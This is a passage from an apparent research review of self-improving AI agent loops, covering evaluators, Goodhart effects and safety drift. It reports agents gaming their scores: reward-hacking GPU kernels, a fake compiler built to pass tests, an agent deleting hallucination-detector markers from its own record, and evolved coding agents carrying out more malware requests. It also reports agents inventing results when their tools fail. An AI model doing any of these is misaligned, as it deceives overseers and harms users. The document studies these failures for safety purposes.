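Evolved meta agents might carry over preferences as well as skill. Several evolved paper reviewers had instructions to reject when in doubt, and a meta agent that had written such instructions might produce harsh maths graders. The best grader's prompt does say "When in doubt, be strict", but this is weak evidence of a carried-over preference, because the grader was built on a hand-made one whose prompt already included instructions to be strict.

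The evolved grader's grades are better evidence of how it changed. It wrongly gave zero to partly correct solutions 106 times, compared with 137 for the hand-made grader, and wrongly gave full marks to almost correct solutions 70 times, compared with 98. It became more lenient on the first group and stricter on the second, and both changes brought its grades closer to those of the human experts. This is only one grader, but it doesn't seem to have simply become harsher.

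Experiments with deliberately corrupted benchmarks give the sceptic stronger evidence. Roesner and Kohno found that when Hyperagents and two other systems learned an unsafe coding habit under one benchmark, the habit carried over to neutral tasks and often persisted after evolution continued on a clean benchmark. This concerns how agents wrote code, not what a meta agent chose to build. Still, where the habit persisted, it came from an earlier evaluator, so looking only at the current one would not explain it.

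An experiment could test whether meta agents carry preferences from one domain to another. One group would evolve on tasks that favour severity and another on tasks that favour leniency, and both would then move to a third domain with the same evaluator. If the agents they built there differed according to the group's earlier tasks, the meta agents would have carried their preferences over. The scoring would then be changed so that the inherited trait lowered the score. If the trait soon faded, the claim that the outer evaluator is the loop's objective would mostly hold. If it survived many generations of lower scores, that would suggest that part of the lasting goal was in the improver. The published transfer runs can't be used to test this, because all five hyperagents came from the same pair of domains.

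### Safety and the limits of improvement

The experiments ran in sandboxes with time limits, restricted internet access and human oversight. Zhang and colleagues warn that such safeguards may become strained as systems improve faster than people can inspect them. They also expect agents to find weaknesses in evaluations, and recommend varied, regularly refreshed tests, extra metrics and human checks. They think safety will depend increasingly on how faithful and robust the evaluation signals are, as well as on constraints on the learning algorithm. In paper review, for example, agents are scored on agreement with past conference decisions, so the loop will reproduce whatever biases those decisions contain.

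Zhang and colleagues say that Hyperagents could improve without bound, but their results don't establish this. They name the fixed tasks, parent selection and evaluation as limits on "truly unbounded progress". In their experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and they suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation signal may be why.

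## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: replacing the evaluator during the search

Hyperagents could rewrite almost everything except its evaluator. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM), which a team from the University of Cambridge, NVIDIA and other institutions released in 2026, can replace the evaluator as well. It is the hardest case for the claim that a loop's lasting goal lies in its outer evaluator, because that evaluator may change during a run.

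The name "Red Queen" comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 hypothesis that species evolve against each other rather than toward a fixed standard of fitness. In a blog post about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, whose tests should get harder as the agents improve. They also warn that a loop works only if its target stays fixed long enough for "improvement" to mean something. Their solution depends on the search method they started from.

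### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that good agents have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption and found only weak support for it. The measures that the DGM and another earlier system use to choose parents correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with how well an agent's lineage later performed. The measure proposed in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reached 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on another.

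It pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

CMP = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade).

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its two children pass 8 and 7, while agent B passes only 9 but its children pass 13 and 14. A's clade, meaning A and its children, has 27 passes in 60 attempts, or 0.45, and B's has 36, or 0.60. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is therefore more likely to build on B, although A itself passes more tasks.

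At the end of a run, the system returns the agent with the highest "best-belief", a deliberately cautious estimate of its pass rate. RQGM uses the 5th percentile of the pass rates consistent with the agent's results. An agent with 80 passes in 100 attempts scores about 0.73, while one with 9 passes in 10 scores about 0.64 because it has been tested less.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes the selection rule but keeps the benchmark fixed. The benchmark has to stay fixed because pooling results makes sense only if an agent has the same chance of passing a task whenever the loop tests it. Wang and colleagues assume this in their theory, and replacing the evaluator halfway through a run would violate that assumption.

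### One epoch

RQGM preserves the assumption by dividing the search into epochs and changing evaluators only between them. Each entry in its archive is a workspace containing several agents. In one experiment, these were a paper writer, a paper reviewer and a meta agent that could rewrite all three. Human decisions to accept or reject real papers provide an answer key for reviewing. Writing has no answer key, so the reviewer serves as the writer's evaluator.

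An epoch goes like this:

1. **Freeze.** The system freezes one reviewer, the incumbent, which grades every writer until the next checkpoint.
2. **Search.** The loop runs much as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Meta agents rewrite reviewers as well as writers, and the system scores the new reviewers on an anchor, a fixed set of papers with known human decisions.
3. **Compare.** At the checkpoint, the reviewer with the highest best-belief on the anchor takes over. The incumbent wins ties.
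4. **Erase.** If a new reviewer has taken over, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the papers and any scores from other sources, then recalculates the rankings.

The anchor for reviewing has 100 papers, half of them accepted by people. Meta agents see results from a separate training set but never from the anchor.

Erasing the old scores let the new reviewer redirect the search. In a control run that kept them, the ranking of agents stayed almost the same after the reviewer was replaced, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new rankings. With erasure, the correlation settled well below 1, though the best lineages usually survived.

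Erasure also requires scoring old agents again. The checkpoints come at doubling intervals, which limits this work to about twice the number of evaluations in the budget. If the system could change reviewers after every evaluation, the work would grow with the square of the budget.

### How much a replacement can lose

A replacement can still make the evaluator worse, because the system compares estimates. Let Q be an evaluator's exact score on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate is within η of it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* proves that

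Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The loss can reach 2η because the system may overestimate the challenger by η and underestimate the incumbent by the same amount. With η = 0.02, an incumbent with an exact score of 0.80 might have an estimate of 0.78. A challenger with an exact score just above 0.76 could then beat it.

The paper doesn't add up these losses over several replacements. Suppose there are five replacements and η = 0.02. If every candidate keeps its first estimate, each new incumbent has a higher estimate than the one before. The last incumbent's estimate is therefore higher than the first's, and the exact score can have fallen by at most 0.04 in total. If the system draws fresh estimates for every candidate at each checkpoint, the bound allows a loss of 0.04 per replacement, or 0.20 in total. RQGM adds new anchor results to its existing ones, so its estimates can change but aren't drawn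 afresh.

An η of 0.02 also leaves a wide margin between the best-belief and the exact score. A reviewer that gets 80 of 100 anchor papers right has a best-belief of 0.73, which is 0.07 below its exact score. This gap does no harm if every candidate has judged all 100 papers, because the order then depends only on how many each got right, and every replacement raises Q. But Q covers only those 100 papers. An 80% accuracy on them has a standard error of four points, so a reviewer that gains one point on the anchor may be no better at judging other papers.

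### Results, and who judged them

The October 2026 version of the paper compares RQGM with a baseline that combines Hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel search and keeps its evaluators frozen.

| Measure | Baseline | RQGM | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, held-out programming tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% | Hidden tests |
| Written papers accepted, average of four reviewers | 21.8% ± 4.0 | 40.5% ± 4.8 | AI reviewers |
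| Proofs, mean score out of 7 | 3.73 ± 0.43 | 4.33 ± 0.41 | AI graders |
| Proofs with full marks | 45.0% ± 6.4 | 48.3% ± 6.5 | AI graders |

The margins are 95% intervals for papers and one standard error for proofs.

DeepSWE has the most objective judge, but its held-out set has only 28 tasks, and each system ran only one search. RQGM passed 23 tasks and the baseline passed 21. On Polyglot, the other coding benchmark, RQGM scored 71.7% and the baseline 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166.

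Better reviewing also seems unlikely to explain the DeepSWE gain. Hidden tests scored the coders there too, and the evolving reviewer provided a second opinion. RQGM replaced this reviewer 11 times, but only the last replacement rejected most of the failing patches. The others accepted at least 82% of them, which the paper acknowledges gave the search almost no signal. Only three of the replacements came before the loop wrote the winning coder, so the last reviewer can't have guided the edits that produced it. The coder may have benefited from changes to code it shared with the reviewer, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected such code. The two extra tasks could also be due to luck.

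The gain in paper writing is much larger than its margin of error. One of the four reviewers came from the same RQGM run as the writer, which might have biased the result, but without that reviewer the averages are still 43.7% and 25.7%. The gain doesn't depend on a longer search either, since RQGM had already found a writer with 38.8% acceptance at about the same cost as the baseline.

The AI reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepting 86%. No human expert read any of the papers, so the result shows that RQGM's papers appeal more to several AI reviewers, but not whether they are better science.

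For proofs, the difference of 0.60 in the mean score is about the size of its standard error. An existing hand-designed prover scored 4.07 ± 0.42 and got full marks 55.0% of the time, more often than RQGM's prover. When the researchers left out the grader that had evolved alongside RQGM's prover, the means were 4.03 for RQGM, 4.08 for the hand-designed prover and 3.60 for the baseline. These results come from 20 problems, so they are weak evidence of any ranking.

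### Where the lasting objective went

The first part of the claim, as originally stated, fails for the writer because the evaluator does not persist. A writer that did well under one reviewer may do badly under the next, and the system throws away the old scores.

The anchor and the rule that selects whichever reviewer does best on it stay fixed. Together they do for reviewers what an ordinary evaluator and selection rule do for agents. The writer's target can change, but only to a reviewer that agrees with the anchor's human decisions at least as well as the previous one, within the error of the estimates.

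If a reviewer needs a judge, that judge seems to need one too. Hyperagents avoided the corresponding regress among improvers by letting the meta agent improve itself, but a reviewer that graded itself could give itself full marks. RQGM instead ends the regress by using labels that people produced before the run began as the final standard.

But the anchor steers the writer only indirectly, because it contains human-written papers and verdicts on them but no machine-written papers. A reviewer can therefore do well on it and still misjudge what the writer produces. DeepSWE makes it possible to check for this problem in the coder's work, because its hidden tests show which patches worked. On 337 patches that both the final reviewer and an earlier one had judged, the final reviewer accepted 19% of the failing patches, compared with 85% for its predecessors. Its improvement on the anchor carried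 over to the coder's work, but it also accepted only 47% of the passing patches, down from 89%.

Reviewers, graders and coders are scored against the same answer key or tests throughout the run, so the researchers can name an overall winner among them. Writers and provers have no anchor of their own, so the researchers name a best one only within each epoch. A writer with 80% acceptance in one epoch is not necessarily better than a writer with 60% in a later one, because different reviewers judged them. To compare writers across a whole run, the researchers had to use the outside panel afterwards.

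Nobody has run the replacement test on the anchor. The test would keep the starting workspace but replace the human decisions with those of a much more lenient conference. If the anchor holds the lasting objective, RQGM should select more lenient reviewers, and the writers should change in turn. If the writers changed less than the reviewers, the difference would show how much of the anchor's influence is lost between the two levels.

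### A penalty for accepting machine-written papers

The missing machine-written papers made the baseline's reviewer too lenient towards such papers. In a test, it accepted 45% of the human papers, but 64% of the papers by the baseline's writer and 86% of those by RQGM's best writer. Optimising a writer against this reviewer would reward whatever led it to accept so many machine-written papers.

The researchers responded by changing the criterion for reviewers. When RQGM replaces a reviewer, it collects the machine-written papers that the old one accepted into a pool. Later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them:

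Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ is the share of good human papers that the reviewer accepts, p₋ is the share of bad human papers that it rejects, and r is the share of the pool that it rejects. Before the change, p₋ had a weight of one half.

The system then chose a much harsher reviewer. On 100 held-out human papers, half of them good, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 84% for a leading reviewer from before the change. Each reviewer's accuracy and acceptance rate together imply these counts:

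| | Before the penalty | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good human papers accepted, out of 50 | 38 | 31 |
| Bad human papers accepted, out of 50 | 4 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 80% |

A four-point difference on 100 papers could be chance, but one would expect the new criterion to reduce accuracy. If the test figures stand in for the anchor scores, the first two terms come to 0.61 for the earlier reviewer and 0.555 for the later one. The later reviewer then scores higher overall if its rejection rate on the pool is more than 22 percentage points higher (0.055/0.25 = 0.22). RQGM had been selecting for agreement with human decisions, and it would now trade some of that agreement for severity toward machine-written papers.

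The paper describes the new reviewer as equally stringent on human and machine-written work. It accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of those by RQGM's writers. Equal rates are fair only if the machine-written papers were as good as the human ones, which nobody checked. The reviewer also became harsher on good human papers, so part of the apparent fairness comes from rejecting more papers of both kinds.

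The penalty also weakens the guarantee, because the contents of the pool change at each replacement, so a reviewer's score can change even if its judgements don't. The paper adds a term for this to its bound. Since the pool has a quarter of the weight, that term could be as large as 0.25, far more than the 0.04 in the earlier example. The loop also now produces part of its own lasting objective. People fixed the formula and the human papers, but RQGM's writers and former reviewers determine what goes into the pool.

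### Growing an evaluator from ten examples

In many fields, a hundred labelled papers would be hard to get. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to build an evaluator from ten examples, five good and five bad. Their system alternates between evolving an agent's library of skills, which are pieces of written guidance, and evolving the metric that grades the agent's practice attempts.

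The metric consists of small detectors that each check for one kind of fault, such as code that crashes or a database query without a grouping step. A language model proposes new detectors and ways of combining them. The system scores each combination by its agreement with the labels on the ten examples and with the majority of detectors on a large unlabelled set, minus a small penalty for complexity, and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper measures the results on a separate locked test set.

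The fair baseline for the evolved metric is the same skill loop given the true answers or the best available rubric. With the evolved metric, the loop achieved 106% of the baseline's improvement on Python problems, 110% on database queries and 88% on business reports. The first two figures are indistinguishable from 100%, given three runs per condition and test sets of about 40 tasks.

The system's safeguards reject a metric that gives no usable verdict on the ten examples or gives everything the same grade. When Zhang and colleagues removed these safeguards, the metric for reports collapsed in all three runs, passing between 94% and 100% of the attempts. This supports the idea that an evaluator needs an anchor, which the researchers say "cannot be manufactured."

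But the agents improved about as much with the collapsed metric as with the sound one. Similarly, the evolved metric for database queries agreed with the true answers only half the time, yet the agents improved as much with it as with the true answers. The researchers attribute this to practice itself and to the error messages from failed attempts, which a language model can use to write useful skills. The score therefore did little to guide improvement in these experiments, which is a problem for the claim. The result resembles that of ELITE, which improved without any scores.

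The regress can return when the outside judge itself needs correction. On the report task, skills evolved under the existing rubric inserted the citation tags that it counted, often in place of the figures the tags were supposed to support. A stronger model, acting as an outside judge, exposed this fault by preferring the original reports in 88% of the pairs in which it had a clear preference. The researchers added a detector for missing figures, and the share of empty tags fell from about 30% to 1%. The judge still preferred the original reports almost as often, because its instructions did not mention that the tags were a required format. Once this was added, it preferred the repaired reports in 77% of the pairs in which it had a clear preference.

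### Should the evaluator change at all?

Iacob and colleagues argue that a fixed test eventually stalls the search, because once every candidate does well on it, the scores no longer distinguish them. An experiment with a frozen reviewer supports this. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, though people had accepted only half of the human papers in the dataset. Evolving evaluators also allow loops on tasks like writing that have no benchmark, and having a reviewer read a patch takes less compute than running the full tests. On Polyglot, RQGM exceeded the baseline's result with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens.

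The argument for a fixed evaluator is that its scores are easy to interpret. Results from the first and last generations are comparable, and people have only one test to inspect for flaws. A fixed answer key can also be enough to find a good reviewer. The baseline searched for reviewers using only human decisions, and its best one was 88% accurate, more accurate than any reviewer reported for RQGM. Replacing reviewers also did not stop writers from persuading their reviewers. In a smaller experiment with the full system, the writers' own reviewer still accepted about 90% of their papers.

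People can also raise the difficulty without giving the loop control of the evaluator. In an experiment with robot rewards, the researchers kept the same kind of scoring but put increasingly large obstacles in a walking robot's path. The resulting agents then wrote rewards for jumping, and all five runs produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five when the task stayed the same. The average height rose from 0.306 to 0.365 metres. The researchers fixed the schedule in advance, so a person could have read every test before the run began.

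The case for changing the evaluator is therefore strongest where no direct test exists, which is also where it is hardest to check that the change helped. Iacob and colleagues concede that an anchor limits an evaluator to what its labels can measure. They want to add richer objectives and use the anchor as a guardrail instead of a target. In the adversarial formula, the human papers still have three-quarters of the weight. If that share shrank, the added objectives would have more influence over which evaluator is selected, and the bound on how much worse an evaluator can get would cover less of what the loop selects for.

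## What happens to behaviour the score does not measure

Benchmarks, like the anchor, measure only some of an agent's behaviour. A coding benchmark, for example, doesn't record whether an agent would write a virus on request. A loop can change that behaviour a great deal while its evaluator stays the same, so a fixed evaluator doesn't prevent drift in unmeasured behaviour.

### Three things that can drift

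The wording of prompts and code can drift, as when some of Promptbreeder's task-prompts turned into nonsense. The drift may be harmless, but it makes the text a poor guide to what the agent will do.

Behaviour the score does not measure can also drift. An agent may become more willing to delete files, or less likely to refuse a harmful request, and still solve as many tasks as before.

Finally, the score can become a worse measure of the intended aim while its form stays the same. Node 114 caused this by altering its own record, but agents can also cause it by finding solutions that the evaluator misjudges. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (HASE), a 2026 paper, describes a system that mostly relies on a lightweight local evaluator and occasionally checks it against a trusted one. On a circle-packing problem, the system twice found solutions that scored well locally but got zero from the trusted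 evaluator, and it repaired the local evaluator both times. After the repairs, the two evaluators agreed on the solutions seen so far but could still disagree on later ones.

The relation between the score and the behaviour it does not measure can also change suddenly. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past actions and ratings in memory. Its rate of unsafe replies was stable until round 60 of 100, then jumped. Shortly before the jump, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

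A fixed evaluator directly guards against only a fall in the score. The score is usually an average, so it can hide losses even in what it measures. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that a gain across a mixture of task groups doesn't guarantee that the agent has kept its ability in each group. If an agent goes from 80% to 95% on web tasks and from 40% to 35% on database tasks, its average rises from 60% to 65%. The loop would keep this version even though it is worse at database tasks.

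### A research agent that games its tests less often

Unmeasured behaviour sometimes improves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports an example from AIDE², a system built by Weco AI. In its inner loop, a research agent edits code for a task, such as training a model, sees a public score for each attempt, and submits one solution when its budget runs out. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it earns a higher grade.

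The grade of an agent a is

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r(x̂ₜ), summing over the T tasks,

where x̂ₜ is the solution that the agent hands in for task t and r is the score of that solution on held-out data. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, combinatorial problems and the design of agent scaffolds. Over seven accepted rewrites, the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

The research agent never sees the held-out data, so it can't tune its solutions to that data. Every agent also gets the same budget for each task, so a rewrite can't win by using a larger one. Separating the held-out score from the public score made a difference: across three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score.

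The protection wasn't complete, because code in the editable part could affect how the system calculated a grade. One task's held-out scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that repaired the measurement by preventing this crash.

The Weco team then tested a behaviour the grade didn't measure. They asked the agents to speed up GPU kernels, a kind of task the loop had never used for selection. Each agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into training loops for three neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation but then crashed in training or lost more than half of that gain there. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* also studies kernels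 by comparing the score an agent sees with results on held-out tasks.

| Agent | Reward hacking, share of 38 kernel-and-network pairs |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Agent accepted at step 47 | 39% |
| Final agent, accepted at step 85 | 32% |
| Human-designed agent | 39% |

These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the gap between the starting and final agents would be about 2.1 standard errors, which is suggestive for a single run. The final agent's lead over the human-designed one is three pairs and could easily be chance. The measure also excludes kernels that bring no speedup, so a rate could fall because an agent got fewer kernels past the threshold.

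The researchers caution that the rates don't show which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is a line the final agent adds to its code-writing prompts, saying that hidden data will decide the score and asking for robust solutions. Another new feature, a rule against choosing lucky high scores, is an unlikely cause because it never changed which solution the agent submitted when the researchers replayed it over the held-out runs.

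The improvement is also less surprising because the grade measured something closely related. An agent that exploited quirks of the public score would tend to submit solutions that did worse on held-out data, and so earn a lower grade. Selection therefore probably worked against gaming in general, even though kernels were not part of the selection.

### Coding agents that solve more tasks and refuse fewer harmful requests

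Shao and colleagues found the opposite pattern in two coding systems, SE-Agent and AFlow. SE-Agent summarises its past attempts into strategies and adds them to its prompt as memory. The researchers ran it for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. AFlow uses test results to guide its search for better workflows, which are arrangements of model calls. The researchers ran it for 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and took the workflow with the best score.

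They then gave each system RedCode-Gen's 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware. Neither system had used these requests while it evolved.

| | SE-Agent | AFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Coding tasks solved | 46.0% → 60.0% | 81.6% → 93.3% |
| Harmful requests refused | 99.4% → 54.4% | 36.3% → 5.6% |
| Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% → 20.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

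When Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, they changed the framing of its prompt as well as its memory. Before evolution, the prompt described it only as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, the prompt also included an instruction to learn from "previous successful software engineering tasks" and a list of the lessons. Some of the fall in refusals may come from this framing, which makes a request for malware look like a routine task. A control with the same framing but empty or irrelevant memories would help separate the effect of the framing from that of the memories.

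Depending on the row, the fall in refusals alone either understates or overstates how much less safe SE-Agent became. After evolution, it neither refused nor succeeded on 25% of the requests. Those replies could be partial, broken or irrelevant code.

AFlow is closer to the other loops because it selects workflows by score. The winning workflow looked innocuous. It generated three answers and had the model choose one. But the model sometimes chose fully working malware over a harmless simulation because the malware was more detailed. Three attempts also give the model three chances to comply. If each attempt independently had the original 36.3% chance of refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the observed 5.6%. The match may be a coincidence, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again.

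Other studies find a change in the same direction, though its size is somewhat uncertain. In *SEABench* (2026), evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unevolved agents paired with them failed none. Those cases came from a search for failures and, according to the paper, may not be representative. Across all the candidate cases from the search, the evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unevolved ones failed 833 (24%). *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates in three model families fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of self-evolution, with most of the loss in the first 200.

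The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that existing work doesn't establish how often drift occurs when nobody is attacking the agent. A proper test would use ordinary candidates, a fixed set of safety questions, and a record of what the loop rejected as well as what it kept.

### Why the two can move in opposite directions

A benchmark of legitimate coding tasks contains no requests that an agent ought to refuse, so refusing can only lose points. An edit that makes the agent more willing to attempt anything therefore won't lower its score and may raise it slightly. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined even when agents learned from harmless experience, and identifies experience focused on carrying out tasks as a key cause. Shao and colleagues similarly suggest that safety declines because repeated feedback strengthens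 a model's existing tendency to pursue the task and please the user.

Whether an unmeasured trait gets better or worse depends largely on how it affects performance on the tasks that the loop measures. Gaming the public score probably lowered the grades of AIDE²'s agents, while AFlow's workflows got no credit for refusing.

The improvement may not require the decline in refusals. Shao and colleagues added a reminder to SE-Agent's prompt that its memories were for reference only and that it should decide for itself. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the share of coding tasks solved stayed at 60.0%. An evaluator that counts only solved tasks would score these two versions equally, so its score would not favour the safer one.

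### How a trait spreads with a useful edit

An invented example shows how a loop can lock in a harmful change. The agent initially solves 50 of 100 coding tasks and refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. The loop scores only the coding tasks and keeps a version only if its score beats the best so far. In the first round, it compares versions A and B.

| Version | Change | Tasks solved | Harmful requests refused | Decision |
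|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Retry after a failed test | 56 | 90 | Discarded |
| B | The same retry, plus "Always deliver complete, working code" | 58 | 65 | Kept |
| C | B with better file search | 63 | 65 | Kept |
| D | C without the added sentence | 61 | 90 | Discarded |

Most of B's gain comes from the retry, but the loop keeps the sentence too because it is part of the same edit. Version C inherits the sentence, although file search has nothing to do with refusals. When version D removes the sentence, the score drops by two points, so the loop discards the repair. If the sentence had no effect on the score, D would tie with C, and a rule that accepts only improvements would still discard D. An archive would keep A and D available as parents, but they would not score higher for refusing more.

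*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points out that in real systems one accepted update can change several components, so judging the update as a unit can hide the change that matters for safety. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that edits one component at a time and tests parent and candidate on the same tasks. That procedure would have shown that the sentence, not the retry, reduced refusals. But a loop that counts only solved tasks could still have kept the sentence because it raised the score by two points.

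Traits can also change by chance. Suppose each accepted edit randomly raises or lowers the refusal rate, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and these shifts are unrelated to the score. After seven accepted edits, the number in AIDE²'s main run, the standard deviation of the total shift is 4 × √7, or about 10.6 points.

The language model's tendencies add up faster, because the same model usually writes every edit. If its edits make agents more compliant, lowering the refusal rate by 3 points each on average, seven edits would lower the expected rate by 21 points, even if the evaluator doesn't favour compliance.

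### Adding safety to the score

The obvious remedy is to measure safety too. In the example, the loop could score each version by

(1 − w) × tasks solved + w × harmful requests refused.

B solves 2 more tasks than A but makes 25 fewer refusals, so A scores higher only if w, the weight on refusals, exceeds 2/27, or about 7.4%. With a smaller weight, the loop still gives up refusals to solve more tasks.

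*SHE* (2026) scores updates on safety and usefulness together. In one run it accepted five updates and rejected later ones that improved one measure without improving the combination. SafeEvolve rejects any candidate that gets worse at safety, ordinary tasks or the quality of its execution. Unlike a weighted sum, this kind of gate prevents gains on other measures from making up for a loss of safety, provided that the safety test can detect the loss.

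Because tests are noisy, a gate may have to tolerate small losses. These can add up, as with RQGM's replacements. Wei and colleagues show that the total loss can reach the sum of the allowances, so an agent allowed to lose 2 points per update could lose 14 over seven updates. Comparing each candidate with the original agent as well as with its parent would limit the total loss.

Wei and colleagues also give a bound on how far a measured change can understate a true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every comparison in the run satisfies

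true change in error ≤ measured change + √(2 ln(KT/δ)/m),

where the loop tests at most K candidates in each of T rounds, on m fresh, independent tasks per round. They derive it for task performance, but it holds for any error rate measured in this way, including the share of harmful requests that an agent fails to refuse. With one candidate per round, 100 rounds, δ = 0.05 and 100 test requests, the margin is 39 percentage points. It takes 10,000 fresh requests per round to reduce it to 3.9. The bound is cautious, but a few dozen reused safety questions clearly can't provide this kind of guarantee.

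Even a real gain may apply only to cases like those in the test. *Harmony Harness* (2026) compared several loops on secure-coding tasks. Among the baselines, the Darwin Gödel Machine made the largest security gain during evolution, but none of that gain transferred to tasks from a different distribution.

Adding a safety measure to the score also leaves every other unmeasured trait unmeasured. A loop that counts refusals may still produce an agent that writes passwords into log files or invents results. Shao and colleagues gave models 30 tasks whose tools they had deliberately broken. Qwen3-Coder made up a result in 22 cases with memories of earlier tasks and 19 without them, and GPT-4.1 did so in 21 and 18. Differences of three cases could be noise, but a refusal test wouldn't detect this behaviour. The designers could add tests for invented results and then for passwords, and the list would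 still be incomplete. Shao and colleagues concede that nobody can foresee every form such drift might take, and they describe their fix for AFlow as a patch that people could write only after finding the problem.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating a change to an agent's scaffold like a change to safety-critical software, with tests hidden from the loop, rules that no edit may break, and a way to restore an earlier version. People still have to choose the tests and rules. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a loop can preserve a safety property over many cycles without human input to its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

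## How optimising a fixed score separates it from its purpose

AFlow's refusals fell because its score didn't include them. A loop can also go wrong on what its evaluator is meant to measure. The test stays the same and the score keeps rising, but a higher score no longer indicates a better agent. Goodhart's law names this failure but doesn't explain its cause, which matters because noise, a crude test and a tampered record need different remedies.

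### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four types of Goodhart effect, in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The proxy M equals the goal G plus a random error,

M = G + error,

so choosing the highest M also tends to choose a large error. The winner is usually good, but not as good as its score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent, whose score dropped on the full benchmark, fits this type. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this seems the easiest type to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct the estimate. If half of the variation in scores is noise, for example, a version that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average.

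In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but fails at the extremes, where optimisation pushes the system. Wang's kitchen robot fits this type best. The sphere that stood in for its arm's reach was presumably a fair approximation for most positions, but it failed at the surface, where the loop ended up. *Embedded Agency* compares the two types to interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

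Causal Goodhart occurs when an action on the system breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. One form is metric manipulation, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Node 114 manipulated its own record in the same way by removing the markers that the hallucination detector searched for.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the people using the metric. One form is the Cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Node 114 belongs here instead if the model removed the markers to get the reward, but its log doesn't show whether that was the reason. A clearer case comes from SpecBench, a 2026 experiment in which a coding agent whose job was to pass a set of tests built a fake compiler. In another form, an agent uses the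 metric to advance a goal it already had. None of the loops from Promptbreeder to the Red Queen Gödel Machine provides good evidence of this second form.

The harm from optimising a fixed score depends on how large the gap between score and goal can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak if over-optimising the measure merely fails to help the goal, and strong if it harms the goal. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how often very large gaps occur, and that harm is more likely when the tail is long. In an improvement loop, an edit that wins nearly every point without doing the task would create such a gap. Even if such edits are rare, a long search has many chances to find one.

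### Eighty versions that never improve

Noise alone can make a loop appear to work. Suppose a loop writes 80 versions of an agent, all with a true success rate of 50%, and scores each on 60 tasks. These are roughly the numbers for the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). The standard deviation of one score is

√(0.5 × 0.5/60) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The best version should therefore score about

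50 + 2.43 × 6.5 ≈ 66%.

The loop would appear to have gained 16 points, although no version is any better than the first.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, the loop accepts a proposal whenever its score beats the current version's. If no proposal is a real improvement, the expected number of acceptances among N proposals is

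1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

With a starting agent and 79 proposals, a chart of the best score would climb in about four steps and look like ordinary progress.

Both calculations assume that the errors in different versions' scores are independent. In practice, versions attempt the same tasks and inherit most of their code, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If any two versions' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the part of the error that differs between versions has half the standard deviation of the whole error (√(1 − 0.75) = 0.5). The false gain then shrinks from 16 points to about 8, and it would be zero if the errors were perfectly correlated.

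Noise can't explain the DGM's main result, a rise from 20% to 50.0% of tasks solved. If 80 versions had all been no better than the first agent, the best score among them on 60 tasks would have been about 33%, even with independent errors.

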